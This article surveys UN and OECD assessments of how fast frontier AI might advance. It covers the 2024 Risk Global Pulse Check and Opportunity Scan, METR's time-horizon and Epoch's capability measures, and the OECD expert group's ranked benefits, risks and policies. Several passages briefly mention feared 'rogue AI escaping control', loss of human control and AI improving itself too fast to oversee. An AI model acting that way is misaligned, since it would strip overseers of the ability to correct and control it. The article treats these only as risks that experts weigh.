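# UN and OECD assessments of how fast frontier AI capabilities could advance

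## The bodies, their reports and what "how fast" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments that want to regulate these models or plan around them need some idea of how quickly they will improve. The United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have tried to provide one since 2023. Between 2024 and 2026 they published four expert assessments that required some view of the pace. The methods were a poll of experts, a ranking of possible benefits and risks, a set of scenarios for 2030, and a review of published research.

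### Who belongs, and who writes

The UN has 193 member states, nearly every country in the world. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on subjects like AI record what members agree on but are not binding in the way a treaty is. The Paris-based OECD has around forty member countries, most of them rich, and works mainly through statistics, research and shared standards. It now runs its AI work jointly with the Global Partnership on AI, which includes some countries outside the OECD, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page.

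The difference in membership matters because the UN is the main way into the international discussion for many countries that have not joined other AI initiatives. A presentation of the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* listed which countries had joined seven international initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the G7's Hiroshima process. The seven G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 African states, had joined none. The count leaves out regional schemes, so it somewhat overstates how isolated those countries are.

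Governments did not write any of the four assessments. The first UN assessment came from the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 people from 33 countries who served in a personal capacity for twelve months. The second came from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a standing body. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 from a list that the Secretary-General chose from more than 2,600 applicants. No more than two members share a nationality, all must disclose their interests, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The Panel cannot set or enforce rules. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that it has the members' "broad consensus", that they are not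 expected to endorse every point, and that it does not represent the UN's views.

OECD staff write the reports, and outside experts advise them. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) draws on the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures (the OECD expert group), which advises on possible long-term developments. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that the group met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The scenarios for 2030 appear in a working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The paper opens with a request that readers not report it as the official view of the OECD or of its member countries.

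None of the four assessments binds governments or represents a government's official position, but governments did negotiate two related texts. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states promised a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, a recurring UN meeting on AI governance at which the Panel presents its report. They created both eleven months later in resolution 79/325.

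| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The OECD holds a foresight workshop on AI |
| 26 October 2023 | The Advisory Body begins its twelve months of work |
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| 22 September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| 14 November 2024 | The OECD publishes the report informed by its expert group |
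| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 |
| 3 February 2026 | The OECD publishes its scenarios for 2030 |
| 3 March 2026 | The Scientific Panel meets for the first time |
| 1 July 2026 | The Scientific Panel releases its preliminary report |
| 6 and 7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues has a similar name to these reports but belongs to a separate series. The nations at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain commissioned that series from independent experts to synthesise the evidence on general-purpose AI. The Scientific Panel cites the 2026 report repeatedly, and the OECD lists its own scenarios among the contributions to it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the series, also co-chairs the Scientific Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

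### Four things that official texts call rapid

In the United Nations report, the Scientific Panel describes "rapid, and in some areas accelerating, progress", which makes two separate claims. If the length of task that an AI system can finish doubled every six months, progress would be rapid but steady. Progress would be accelerating if the doublings came closer together, which is a stronger claim and needs much more evidence.

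For example, two systems might both start out able to finish one-hour tasks. The length of task System A can finish doubles every six months. System B's first doubling also takes six months, but its next four take five, four, three and two months.

| Months from the start | System A: steady doubling time | System B: shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
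| 11 | 3.6 hours | 4 hours |
| 15 | 5.7 hours | 8 hours |
| 18 | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 20 | 10 hours | 32 hours |

For most of the first year, the two are practically the same. Even at month 18, they differ by a factor of two, which is about the margin of error in past measurements of a single model. By month 20, they differ by a factor of three, and the gap is growing quickly. An observer has to wait, or pool measurements of many models, to tell which system they are observing.

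Whether progress is "accelerating" also depends on the scale used. System A gains one hour in its first six months, two in the next six and four in the six after that, so in hours it speeds up too. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, System A is a straight line and System B bends upwards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, looked for such a bend by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. On three of four measures, two straight lines, the later one steeper, predicted that data better than a single line. The test assumes one clean break, although real accelerations may be gradual. Epoch AI acknowledges this simplification for its related work on detecting accelerations.

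The research feedback loop is a causal claim that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Such a loop could be running while the measured rate of progress stays constant, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The rate can also rise for other reasons. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up it found in 2024 roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. So a faster measured rate does not by itself show that AI is improving AI, and neither does heavy use of AI inside the laboratories. The Scientific Panel cites reports that developers generate 75% of their new code with AI, and attributes the expectation that this will speed up progress to "some forecasters".

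Finally, "rapid" can describe how fast people adopt AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, a figure the Panel uses to contrast AI with electricity and the internet. Adoption could keep rising for years after models stopped improving, as people found new uses for existing ones. A model can also get much better at research mathematics without most office workers noticing. The Panel treats the technology, access to it, adoption, wider diffusion and economic results as separate stages, and costs and missing skills can cause delays along the way.

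### The time horizon

Two measures carry most of the weight when the Scientific Panel discusses speed. The first comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. (An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps towards a goal.)

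METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has a collection of well over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task; for the remainder it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that links its chance of success to task length. In symbols:

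$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log h - \log t]\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how sharply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

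A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so the horizon is not how long an agent works alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also fail at some two-hour jobs. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

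What the measure mostly leaves out is ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a clear finish, and they suit a newcomer with no background knowledge of the project. Most jobs involve other people, unstated context and results that no program can score. Other fields can also look very different. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, though they were growing at similar rates. For the question of speed that is fairly good news: the level does not carry over from software to other work, but the growth rate sometimes does. (Self-driving was an exception, at about 0.6 doublings a year.)

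The measure is also imprecise. In a note on its limitations, METR (2026) gives the horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The range is wide because METR is running short of tasks hard enough for the newest models to fail, and it now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. As hard tasks run short, small choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. Such a mistake directly affects estimates of acceleration, because it shifts the recent end of the trend line and barely moves the older end. METR's Tom Cunningham also points out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so if METR has misjudged their length, it may have misjudged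 how much progress sped up in 2025.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, wear out. Within one to three years the best models get nearly everything right, and the test can no longer tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by stitching about 40 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI gives the formula:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

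$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which becomes its index score, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The method needs some models to have scores on more than one benchmark. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock competition and 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. GPT-4's scores therefore determine the distance in difficulty between the first two tests, and GPT-5's scores determine the distance between the second and third. This puts both models on one scale even if nobody tested GPT-4 on FrontierMath.

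This is nearly the same equation as METR's. Both subtract difficulty from ability and pass the result through an S-curve, but METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch infers it from the models' own scores. The time horizon therefore has a unit anyone can understand but covers a narrow band of work, while the index covers a much wider range in points that mean nothing by themselves. Epoch anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each extra point multiplies a model's ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by a fixed amount, so a steady gain in points per year already means compounding improvement, and acceleration means that the yearly gain rises.

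Because the index gives each model a single number, a model that is superb at mathematics and poor at operating a computer can score the same as one that is middling at both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, defends the single scale for its simplicity and reports that the results agree with expert assessments of the models. Epoch AI discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper and helped to write it, though Epoch owns the index. Some of the scores come from the models' developers. The index does not measure abilities that no benchmark tests.

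The index's estimates are least reliable for the early years. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126, with a range from 115 to 133, and advises caution with any estimate from before 2023. A claim of acceleration compares a recent slope with an earlier one, so it relies partly on the weakest data. In November 2026, after the Panel had used the index, Epoch AI also announced on its *Our latest work* page that it was moving the index to a different statistical model.

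### Development and acceleration

Two views of AI recur in these documents. In the development framing, AI is chiefly a question of access, capacity and benefit for poorer countries. The acceleration concern is that capabilities may improve too fast for safeguards and governments to keep up. Speakers raised both when the United Nations (2026) launched the preliminary report on 1 July. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that "AI will not close divides by itself", then spoke of institutions, skills and data. Bengio told the same audience that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

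The Panel holds both concerns, which are compatible but involve different kinds of speed. Someone who thinks about development will mostly ask how fast AI spreads and to whom, and will notice that adoption in the global South lags far behind the North however quickly the best models improve. The acceleration concern is about whether the models' rate of improvement is rising and whether the results of AI research have begun to speed up further AI research. It also raises a timing problem that the Panel calls the evidence dilemma. Governments must either act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may arrive too late to use.

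## How the UN advisory body polled experts and what it concluded in 2024

The Advisory Body's task was to advise on how countries should govern AI together. It considered forecasts because advice on institutions depends on how fast the technology is changing. Its terms of reference set deadlines of 31 December 2023 for a first report and 31 August 2024 for a second, which could include detailed proposals for an international AI agency. Between the two reports, the members asked the office of the UN's technology envoy to run two surveys. The Risk Global Pulse Check, in May 2024, covered dangers and the pace of change, and the Opportunity Scan, in August, covered benefits.

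### Why a poll

A poll suited the UN advisory body, which existed for only twelve months. The risk survey took thirteen days, while a systematic review of research would have taken much of the year. There was also little research to review on how fast AI capabilities were advancing, since METR introduced the time horizon and Epoch AI the Capabilities Index only in 2025. A poll could also show how concerns about harms differ between places such as Nairobi and Berlin, which no benchmark can measure.

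The advisory body's members wanted to hear from countries that other AI initiatives had left out. A research review would have relied heavily on work from the few places that build frontier models. In the final United Nations report, the members noted that answers varied by region and gender, and argued that policy agendas could miss some people's concerns without inclusive representation. The annex on the poll does not compare it with other methods, so the reasons given here are partly inferred.

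### The Risk Global Pulse Check

Amandeep Singh Gill headed the envoy's office and also sat on the Advisory Body. His office built the invitation list from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, including people who had attended "deep dives", expert discussions of single subjects such as education or military AI. While the poll was open, from 13 to 25 May 2024, the office kept inviting people it found through early respondents and regional networks, particularly from regions that such discussions often neglect. In total, 348 people from 68 countries replied.

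Half of the respondents, 175 people, were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group, which here covers western Europe, Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Türkiye and the United States. Another 67 came from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from eastern Europe. About three quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of technology. Just over a third, 127 people, had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

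Two questions dealt with speed. The first asked whether, "in the next 18 months, compared to the last 3 months", respondents expected the pace of technical change in AI to rise or fall, and gave the development and release of new models as an example. The second asked the same about the pace of adoption, with new uses in business and government as the example. The United Nations report gives these results:

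| Expected change in pace | Technical change | Adoption and application |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially accelerate | 30% | 34% |
| Accelerate | 44% | 55% |
| Remain the same | 21% | 10% |
| Decelerate | 5% | 0% |
| Substantially decelerate | 0% | 0% |

Among respondents, 74% expected technical change to speed up and 89% expected adoption to do so. Respondents from outside the Western group were more likely to expect faster technical change. Among people who train or develop AI, 71% expected it, compared with 76% of other respondents, but the groups were small enough that this gap could be due to chance.

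Of the respondents, 71% were concerned or very concerned that damage from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Half had grown more worried over the previous three months, and almost nobody had grown less worried. Respondents then rated fourteen kinds of harm from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The table shows the six that worried the most people, two from the middle and the bottom two.

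| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average rating, Western group | Average rating, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state groups | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised people | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
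| Use by states that harms individuals, such as surveillance | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as medicine | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Respondents outside the Western group rated twelve of the fourteen harms higher than those in it did. The widest gaps were over wrong information in critical fields and unintended autonomous actions. Loss of control worried respondents from the rest of the world more, which is a little surprising because it is often described as a preoccupation of rich countries. On the overall question, respondents from Africa were the most concerned, with an average of 4.26, and those from Asia and the Pacific the least, with 3.79. Women rated every harm higher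 than men did.

The low ranking of loss of control does not necessarily mean that experts considered it a minor risk, because the poll asked only about the next 18 months. Someone who considered it the most serious danger but expected it in five years could honestly have answered "not concerned". The free-text answers were more informative. When asked which trends might have the most surprising or significant effect on risk, one in six of those who were very concerned about unintended harms named agentic systems.

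### What "accelerate" can mean without a unit

The speed questions did not specify how to measure speed, so each respondent had to decide. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles steadily every six months, the average monthly gain in minutes over the next 18 months is nearly four times that of the last three. A respondent who measured speed in minutes could reasonably tick "substantially accelerate". Someone who counted doublings could make the same forecast and tick "remain the same". A third respondent might take the question's example literally and count model releases.

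The three-month comparison period also adds noise, because a few launches can affect how fast progress seems over such a short time. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day the poll opened. Respondents who found that spring unusually busy had to expect faster future progress to answer "accelerate" than those who found it quiet.

The 74% is a share of people, not a probability, and it would be the same if each of them had thought acceleration only slightly more likely than not. It also does not show how large a speed-up they had in mind, because "accelerate" covers both a modest rise from a slow pace and the start of a research feedback loop. The published percentages exclude people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer. The number of people excluded is not given, though it would have been useful for a question about the future pace of a technology.

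Only about one respondent in twenty expected technical change to slow down. On any plausible reading of the question, the specialists polled in 2024 did not think AI was about to stall.

### Who chose to answer

In its report, the United Nations Advisory Body called the respondents a "strong, balanced global sample". The sample was balanced in one respect, as it divided almost evenly between the Western group and everyone else, with nearly the same mix of men and women in each group. Regions could therefore be compared without mostly comparing men with women.

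The sample was not random, though. People on a UN technology office's contact list have mostly chosen to work on AI policy, and someone who thinks the subject is overblown is less likely to be on the list or to fill in the questionnaire. Early respondents tend to refer people who think as they do. The annex does not state how many people the office invited, so readers cannot calculate the response rate or guess how those who did not reply differed. The even regional split also affected the headline figure, because people outside the Western group more often expected technical acceleration. A sample with fewer of them would have produced a somewhat lower number. There is no obviously correct mix, because nobody knows how the world's AI experts are distributed across regions.

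Respondents who build AI gave nearly the same answers as the rest, which is some evidence against the suspicion that policy specialists simply exaggerated the pace. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the builders were recruited through the same contacts. A United Nations web page describes the poll as the most comprehensive global horizon scan of AI risks to date. That may well be true of its geographical reach, but reach has little bearing on how good the forecasts were.

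### The Opportunity Scan

The second survey ran from 9 to 21 August 2024, closing ten days before the deadline for the final report, so it is unlikely to have shaped the recommendations much. The office invited more than 1,000 people, and 121 from 38 countries replied, a response rate of at most about 12%. The survey asked only about positive effects. Only the 78 people who reported specific knowledge of poorer countries answered the questions about those countries.

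The survey's main question was better designed than the one about acceleration because it asked for a date and specified a probability. Respondents estimated the date by which AI was likely (a chance of 50% or more) to have a major positive impact. They answered separately for two groups of countries and for three areas, including progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the seventeen goals that UN members set for 2030.

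| Expected a major positive impact within three years on | High and upper-middle-income countries | Lower-middle and low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | about 70% | 28% |
| Economic activity | about 50% | 32% |
| The Sustainable Development Goals | 46% | 21% |

About four in ten chose the most distant option, "longer than 10 years / never", for the last of these in poorer countries. The Advisory Body described them as expecting a major impact to be at least ten years away, but the option also covered people who thought it would never happen. Respondents were even more pessimistic about inequality. Two in three expected AI to do nothing to reduce it over the next three years, in richer or poorer countries.

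When asked what made it harder for poorer countries to benefit from AI, the experts gave the highest ratings to weak communications infrastructure and poor access to computing power. The lowest-rated of the thirteen barriers was a lack of international governance and standards, although it still averaged 3.71 out of 5. The experts did not attribute the delay in benefits to slow progress in AI. If they were right, faster improvement in frontier models would not by itself bring the benefits much sooner.

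The scan also shows, unintentionally, how much wording matters. In a second question, the same respondents rated how much they expected AI to contribute over the next three years, on a scale from no positive impact to a transformative one. For science in richer countries, only about 38% chose "major" or "transformative", compared with roughly 70% for the same period on the question about dates. The Advisory Body suggested in a note that the 50% threshold might explain the difference. That seems right, because someone who thinks a major impact is slightly more likely than not within three years will give that date, but may still choose a milder answer when asked what to expect. The Pulse Check asked about the pace of technical change in only one way, so it is unclear how much a different wording would have changed its 74% result.

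### What the two reports state about speed

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report in December 2023, only two months after the body formed, as the law professor David Kaye noted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). Its members treated acceleration as settled and gave no measurements to support it. They wrote that institutions must prepare for a world in which "the pace of change is only going to increase", and that technical advances "continue accelerating", widening the gap in understanding between the companies that develop AI and those who would regulate it.

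Nine months later, the members had the poll. In the final report, they cited its 74% and 89% figures when explaining why AI strains existing institutions, but included no benchmark results or trends in computing power there. The poll allowed them to report what experts believed where they had previously made only an assertion. Elsewhere, they still used "accelerating AI" as a plain description, which is a stronger claim than a poll of expectations can support.

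The members' statements about unpredictability are bolder and, arguably, better grounded. They wrote in the United Nations report that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs "or predict its evolution", and they saw "a high probability of technical breakthroughs" that would dramatically change the current range of models. Both claims are reasons to doubt any confident view of the pace, and the members were mostly consistent about this. They called the future of the technology open and described two possible directions, in which either fewer and fewer corporations develop ever larger models or many small and medium-sized models serve a wide variety of uses. They wanted their recommendations to make the second more likely, and so treated the path of AI as something that policy could partly determine.

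The members treated extreme outcomes differently in the two reports. In 2023 they recorded a concern that uncontrollable AI might threaten humanity's existence, while noting the debate over how to assess such threats. They wrote that "rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out, and they appealed to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a danger does not excuse inaction. In the final report, they wrote that some of the people they had consulted feared extinction, while others hoped for boundless benefits. The members said they did not know which future was more likely and had focused on near-term opportunities and risks. They mentioned uncontrollable AI again mainly as a reason governments might one day want a stronger institution. They raised "superintelligence" for the same reason, though they judged it absent from the systems of the time.

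This leaves readers without a view on when, or whether, AI might match people across the full range of mental work, which is what most researchers mean by artificial general intelligence. One reason may be that the group's members would probably have struggled to agree on a date or a probability. They included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; Jaan Tallinn, a longtime funder of research on existential risk; and Abeba Birhane, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims.

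The final report states that it represents "a majority consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Its annexes contain no dissenting opinions, so outsiders cannot tell how many members wanted a stronger warning about loss of control or thought the talk of acceleration was exaggerated. The poll is more informative on this point because it shows how many people disagreed and in which direction.

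### A panel to keep watch

The members could not determine how fast AI would advance, so they proposed a body that would keep assessing it. The interim United Nations report noted that no authoritative institution existed for assessing the future of AI, and that agreement on "the direction and pace of AI technologies" would help governments. It suggested an expert-led process, like the UN's climate panel, that would report on AI's trajectory "say every six months" and arrange with companies for access to information. However, the report's summary table lists a six-monthly review of countries' AI policies under scientific assessment, so the members had apparently not yet decided whether to track the technology or the rules about it.

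The final report set out three kinds of publication for an independent scientific panel:

- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agree on technology trends and where more research is needed
- quarterly digests of research on how AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, especially in neglected areas
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks or serious gaps in governance

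The regular check on capabilities had thus slowed from every six months to once a year, while the most frequent publication was to cover useful applications. If the length of task models can finish doubles every six months, it quadruples between annual reports. The ad hoc reports were presumably meant to fill the gap, but someone has to notice a new risk before commissioning one. The members also imagined "an annual risk survey from the world's experts" to help set the agenda for intergovernmental talks, which might have made something like the Pulse Check permanent.

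Under this design, the panel would have 30 to 50 members serving in a personal capacity, chosen from government nominees and self-nominated candidates. It would run for an initial three to five years, meet mostly online and perhaps twice a year in person, and draw on existing research without necessarily doing its own. Governments later negotiated a different version. The Advisory Body also favored light institutions in its other proposals, citing uncertainty about the technology as one reason. It wanted a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, partly so that someone would already be in place to adjust the rules when an unforeseen breakthrough came.

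### When an agency might become necessary

The members did not recommend the agency that their terms of reference had asked them to consider. They wrote in the final United Nations report that, according to their consultations, nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also doubted the most popular model, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to use them, whereas AI's strongest capabilities are spread across companies as well as states, and weaponised AI is likely to be inexpensive to build and easy to hide.

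The UN advisory body said it might reconsider if AI risks became more serious and more concentrated. Governments might then need an institution that could investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. Possible thresholds included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence.

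The members did not propose a test score, level of autonomy or rate of progress to mark any of these thresholds, so two governments could disagree about whether the same system had crossed one. Only the first threshold clearly allows action before the dangerous system exists. The members warned that AI is so fast and opaque that governments might react too late if they waited for a danger to appear. They proposed that experts monitor emerging developments, and said the scientific panel could commission research on the question for its quarterly digests.

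Monitoring helps only if there is time to act on what it finds. As a precedent, the members cited limits on chemical weapons, which began with the Hague Convention of 1899 and led to a full ban only in 1993. They expected AI institutions to develop faster, but the interim United Nations report estimated that setting up enforcement, verification or an emergency capacity with "off-switches" would take more than 36 months. On that estimate, if governments began building an agency the day a warning sign appeared, it would lack its strongest powers for at least three years, twice the period that the Pulse Check had asked its experts to look ahead.

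## How the OECD expert group ranked future benefits and risks

The OECD began asking experts about the future of AI a year before the UN set up its Advisory Body. On 20 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, OECD staff met eleven outside experts at a closed workshop, part of an initiative called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. Four of the experts worked at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, and most of the others worked at centres or charities concerned with long-term risks from AI.

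### Milestones without dates

According to notes the OECD published in 2023, the experts named several milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One was combining reinforcement learning with foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and letting the resulting systems act in the world, for example by using the internet. Such systems could work as agents that edit and analyse documents and send them to the right people. Another milestone was whether models wrote below, at, above or far above the human level. The experts thought that solving some known problems, such as models inventing plausible facts, might count too.

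The notes contain no year or probability for any of this. The experts expected developers to keep using more data and computing power, which they considered an expensive but robust way to make progress. They were wary of forecasts because AI forecasters mostly assumed that current trends would continue at a steady pace, even though unexpected breakthroughs in hardware and software had already changed the path of AI. Forecasters who assume steady progress will tend to miss an acceleration until it shows up in the data.

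The experts were more definite about risks. They agreed that future AI could pose critical and potentially existential risks, that many of these would grow continuously as systems improved and spread, and that governments should therefore act before the risks escalated. They also said there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are". The OECD described the workshop as an initial scoping discussion and promised to consult more widely.

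### A group with AGI in its remit

The wider consultation was with the Expert Group on AI Futures, which had 54 members from at least 21 countries at its first official meeting on 13 July 2023, according to the OECD's summary (2023). Seven of the eleven outside experts from the workshop attended. So did staff of DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of large technology companies. The co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official.

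In its concept note for the group, the OECD asked for insights into milestones, long-term benefits and risks, and possible policies. It expressly included AGI. The OECD acknowledged that "views differ on the likelihood and timing of AGI", but claimed that experts broadly agree that governments should plan for the possibility and reduce the risks well in advance.

The first meeting suggested a weaker consensus. Members disagreed about the potential for AGI, its effects, and how much attention it deserved compared with the harms of existing systems. Some thought governments tended to regulate hypothetical harms too early. Others worried that the public and policymakers did not understand exponential trends, such as the growth in computing power used for leading models. The members agreed that their publications should reflect these differences rather than force a consensus.

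### From 131 items to three lists of ten

OECD staff first collected possible benefits, risks and policies from research and earlier events. Members then added to this list and checked it, resulting in 131 items. The staff turned these into a survey and sent it out in August 2023.

Members scored each item from 0 to 10 on importance and on actionability, according to the OECD's summary of the September 2023 meeting. Importance meant how much governments should focus on the item, given the size and probability of its effects. An 8 placed it "among the most important issues", and only the single most important issue deserved a 10. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if the political will existed. The staff suggested thinking about the next 10 to 20 years when scoring actionability.

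The staff plotted the items on a chart with importance on one axis and actionability on the other. They classed important items that governments could readily act on as "policy opportunities" and important items that were harder to act on as needing "heightened attention". They also calculated the variance of the scores to measure how far members disagreed, which was sensible for such a mixed group because an average can hide disagreement. For example, a risk would average 5 if ten people all rated it 5 or if five rated it 9 and five rated it 1, but the variance would be zero in the first case and 16 in the second.

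The OECD's meeting summaries do not give the number of respondents or the scores for individual items. OECD staff left the scores out of the September summary because late responses were still changing them, but reported that members had rated risks somewhat higher than benefits. Some members thought this was because people find it easier to grasp the familiar idea of AI safety than to imagine benefits that do not exist yet.

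Members discussed the early results over two sessions in September, under the Chatham House Rule. The staff then selected items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. This filter left out anything that members considered vital but nearly impossible to fix, a strange omission for an exercise about dangerous futures. From the remaining items, the staff built several desirable and undesirable futures, including an international race to the bottom on safety. In November 2023, the group worked through scenarios based on these futures.

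By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members, and the staff had drafted a report that cut the items to ten of each kind. The OECD gave the new totals in its summary of that month's meeting:

| | Items in the 2023 survey | Items by June 2024 | Items in the report | Share of the June 2024 items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 21 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Risks | 43 | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Policies | 67 | 66 | 10 | 15% |

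Members could comment on the draft before it went to the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, where government delegates sit. It is unclear from the meeting summaries how much the final choice depended on the survey scores and how much on the staff's own judgement.

### What made the lists

The report came out on 14 November 2024. The OECD's web summary of it, *AI's potential futures*, sets out the three lists. The rows below follow the order of each list, but the entries in a row are unrelated.

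| Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | More sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| Economic growth | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses ("red lines") |
| Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure by developers |
| Progress on global problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
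| Better decisions and forecasts | Concentration of power | Less competitive racing |
| Better information | Disasters in critical systems | Investment in safety research |
| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparing workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | A stronger civil society |
| Empowered citizens | Opacity and weak accountability | Less concentration of power |
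| More accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

Inequality appears as something AI could reduce or worsen, depending on who shares in the gains. The entry on growth covers an even wider range of outcomes, with the OECD citing estimates from a 1% to 7% rise in global output by 2033 to a tenfold increase over several decades. The OECD calls the tenfold estimate speculative and conditional on AGI. Members could therefore support this item even if they disagreed completely about how far AI would advance.

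### The items that depend on speed

The risk of competitive races is that companies and countries put speed ahead of safety and release systems without enough testing. A laboratory that fears a rival will beat it by a month has a reason to cut tests short, whether the whole field is moving quickly or slowly. Racing can also make the field move faster, so the pace depends partly on choices that governments could influence. The OECD proposes that governments agree on global safety standards, which would remove some of the advantage of skipping precautions.

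The list does not include loss of control as a separate risk. The closest entry is misaligned objectives, which covers systems whose goals do not match what people intended. The OECD's web summary gives the example of a recruitment tool that repeats past discrimination, and says harm from misalignment could grow, possibly to catastrophe, as AI becomes more autonomous.

The survey may explain the choice. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that some members rated loss of control among the most important risks, while others rated it among the least important. They agreed much more about the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values, which ranked among the most important risks. A member can accept that these methods are missing today without believing that highly capable systems are coming soon, but rating loss of control, at least in its extreme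 form, requires a view about future capabilities. The OECD chapter links this risk to speed, because some experts fear that AI could improve itself too quickly for people to keep control. Divided ratings, like the five 9s and five 1s above, produce a middling average, so a list of top averages would leave out loss of control even if half the group thought it the most serious risk.

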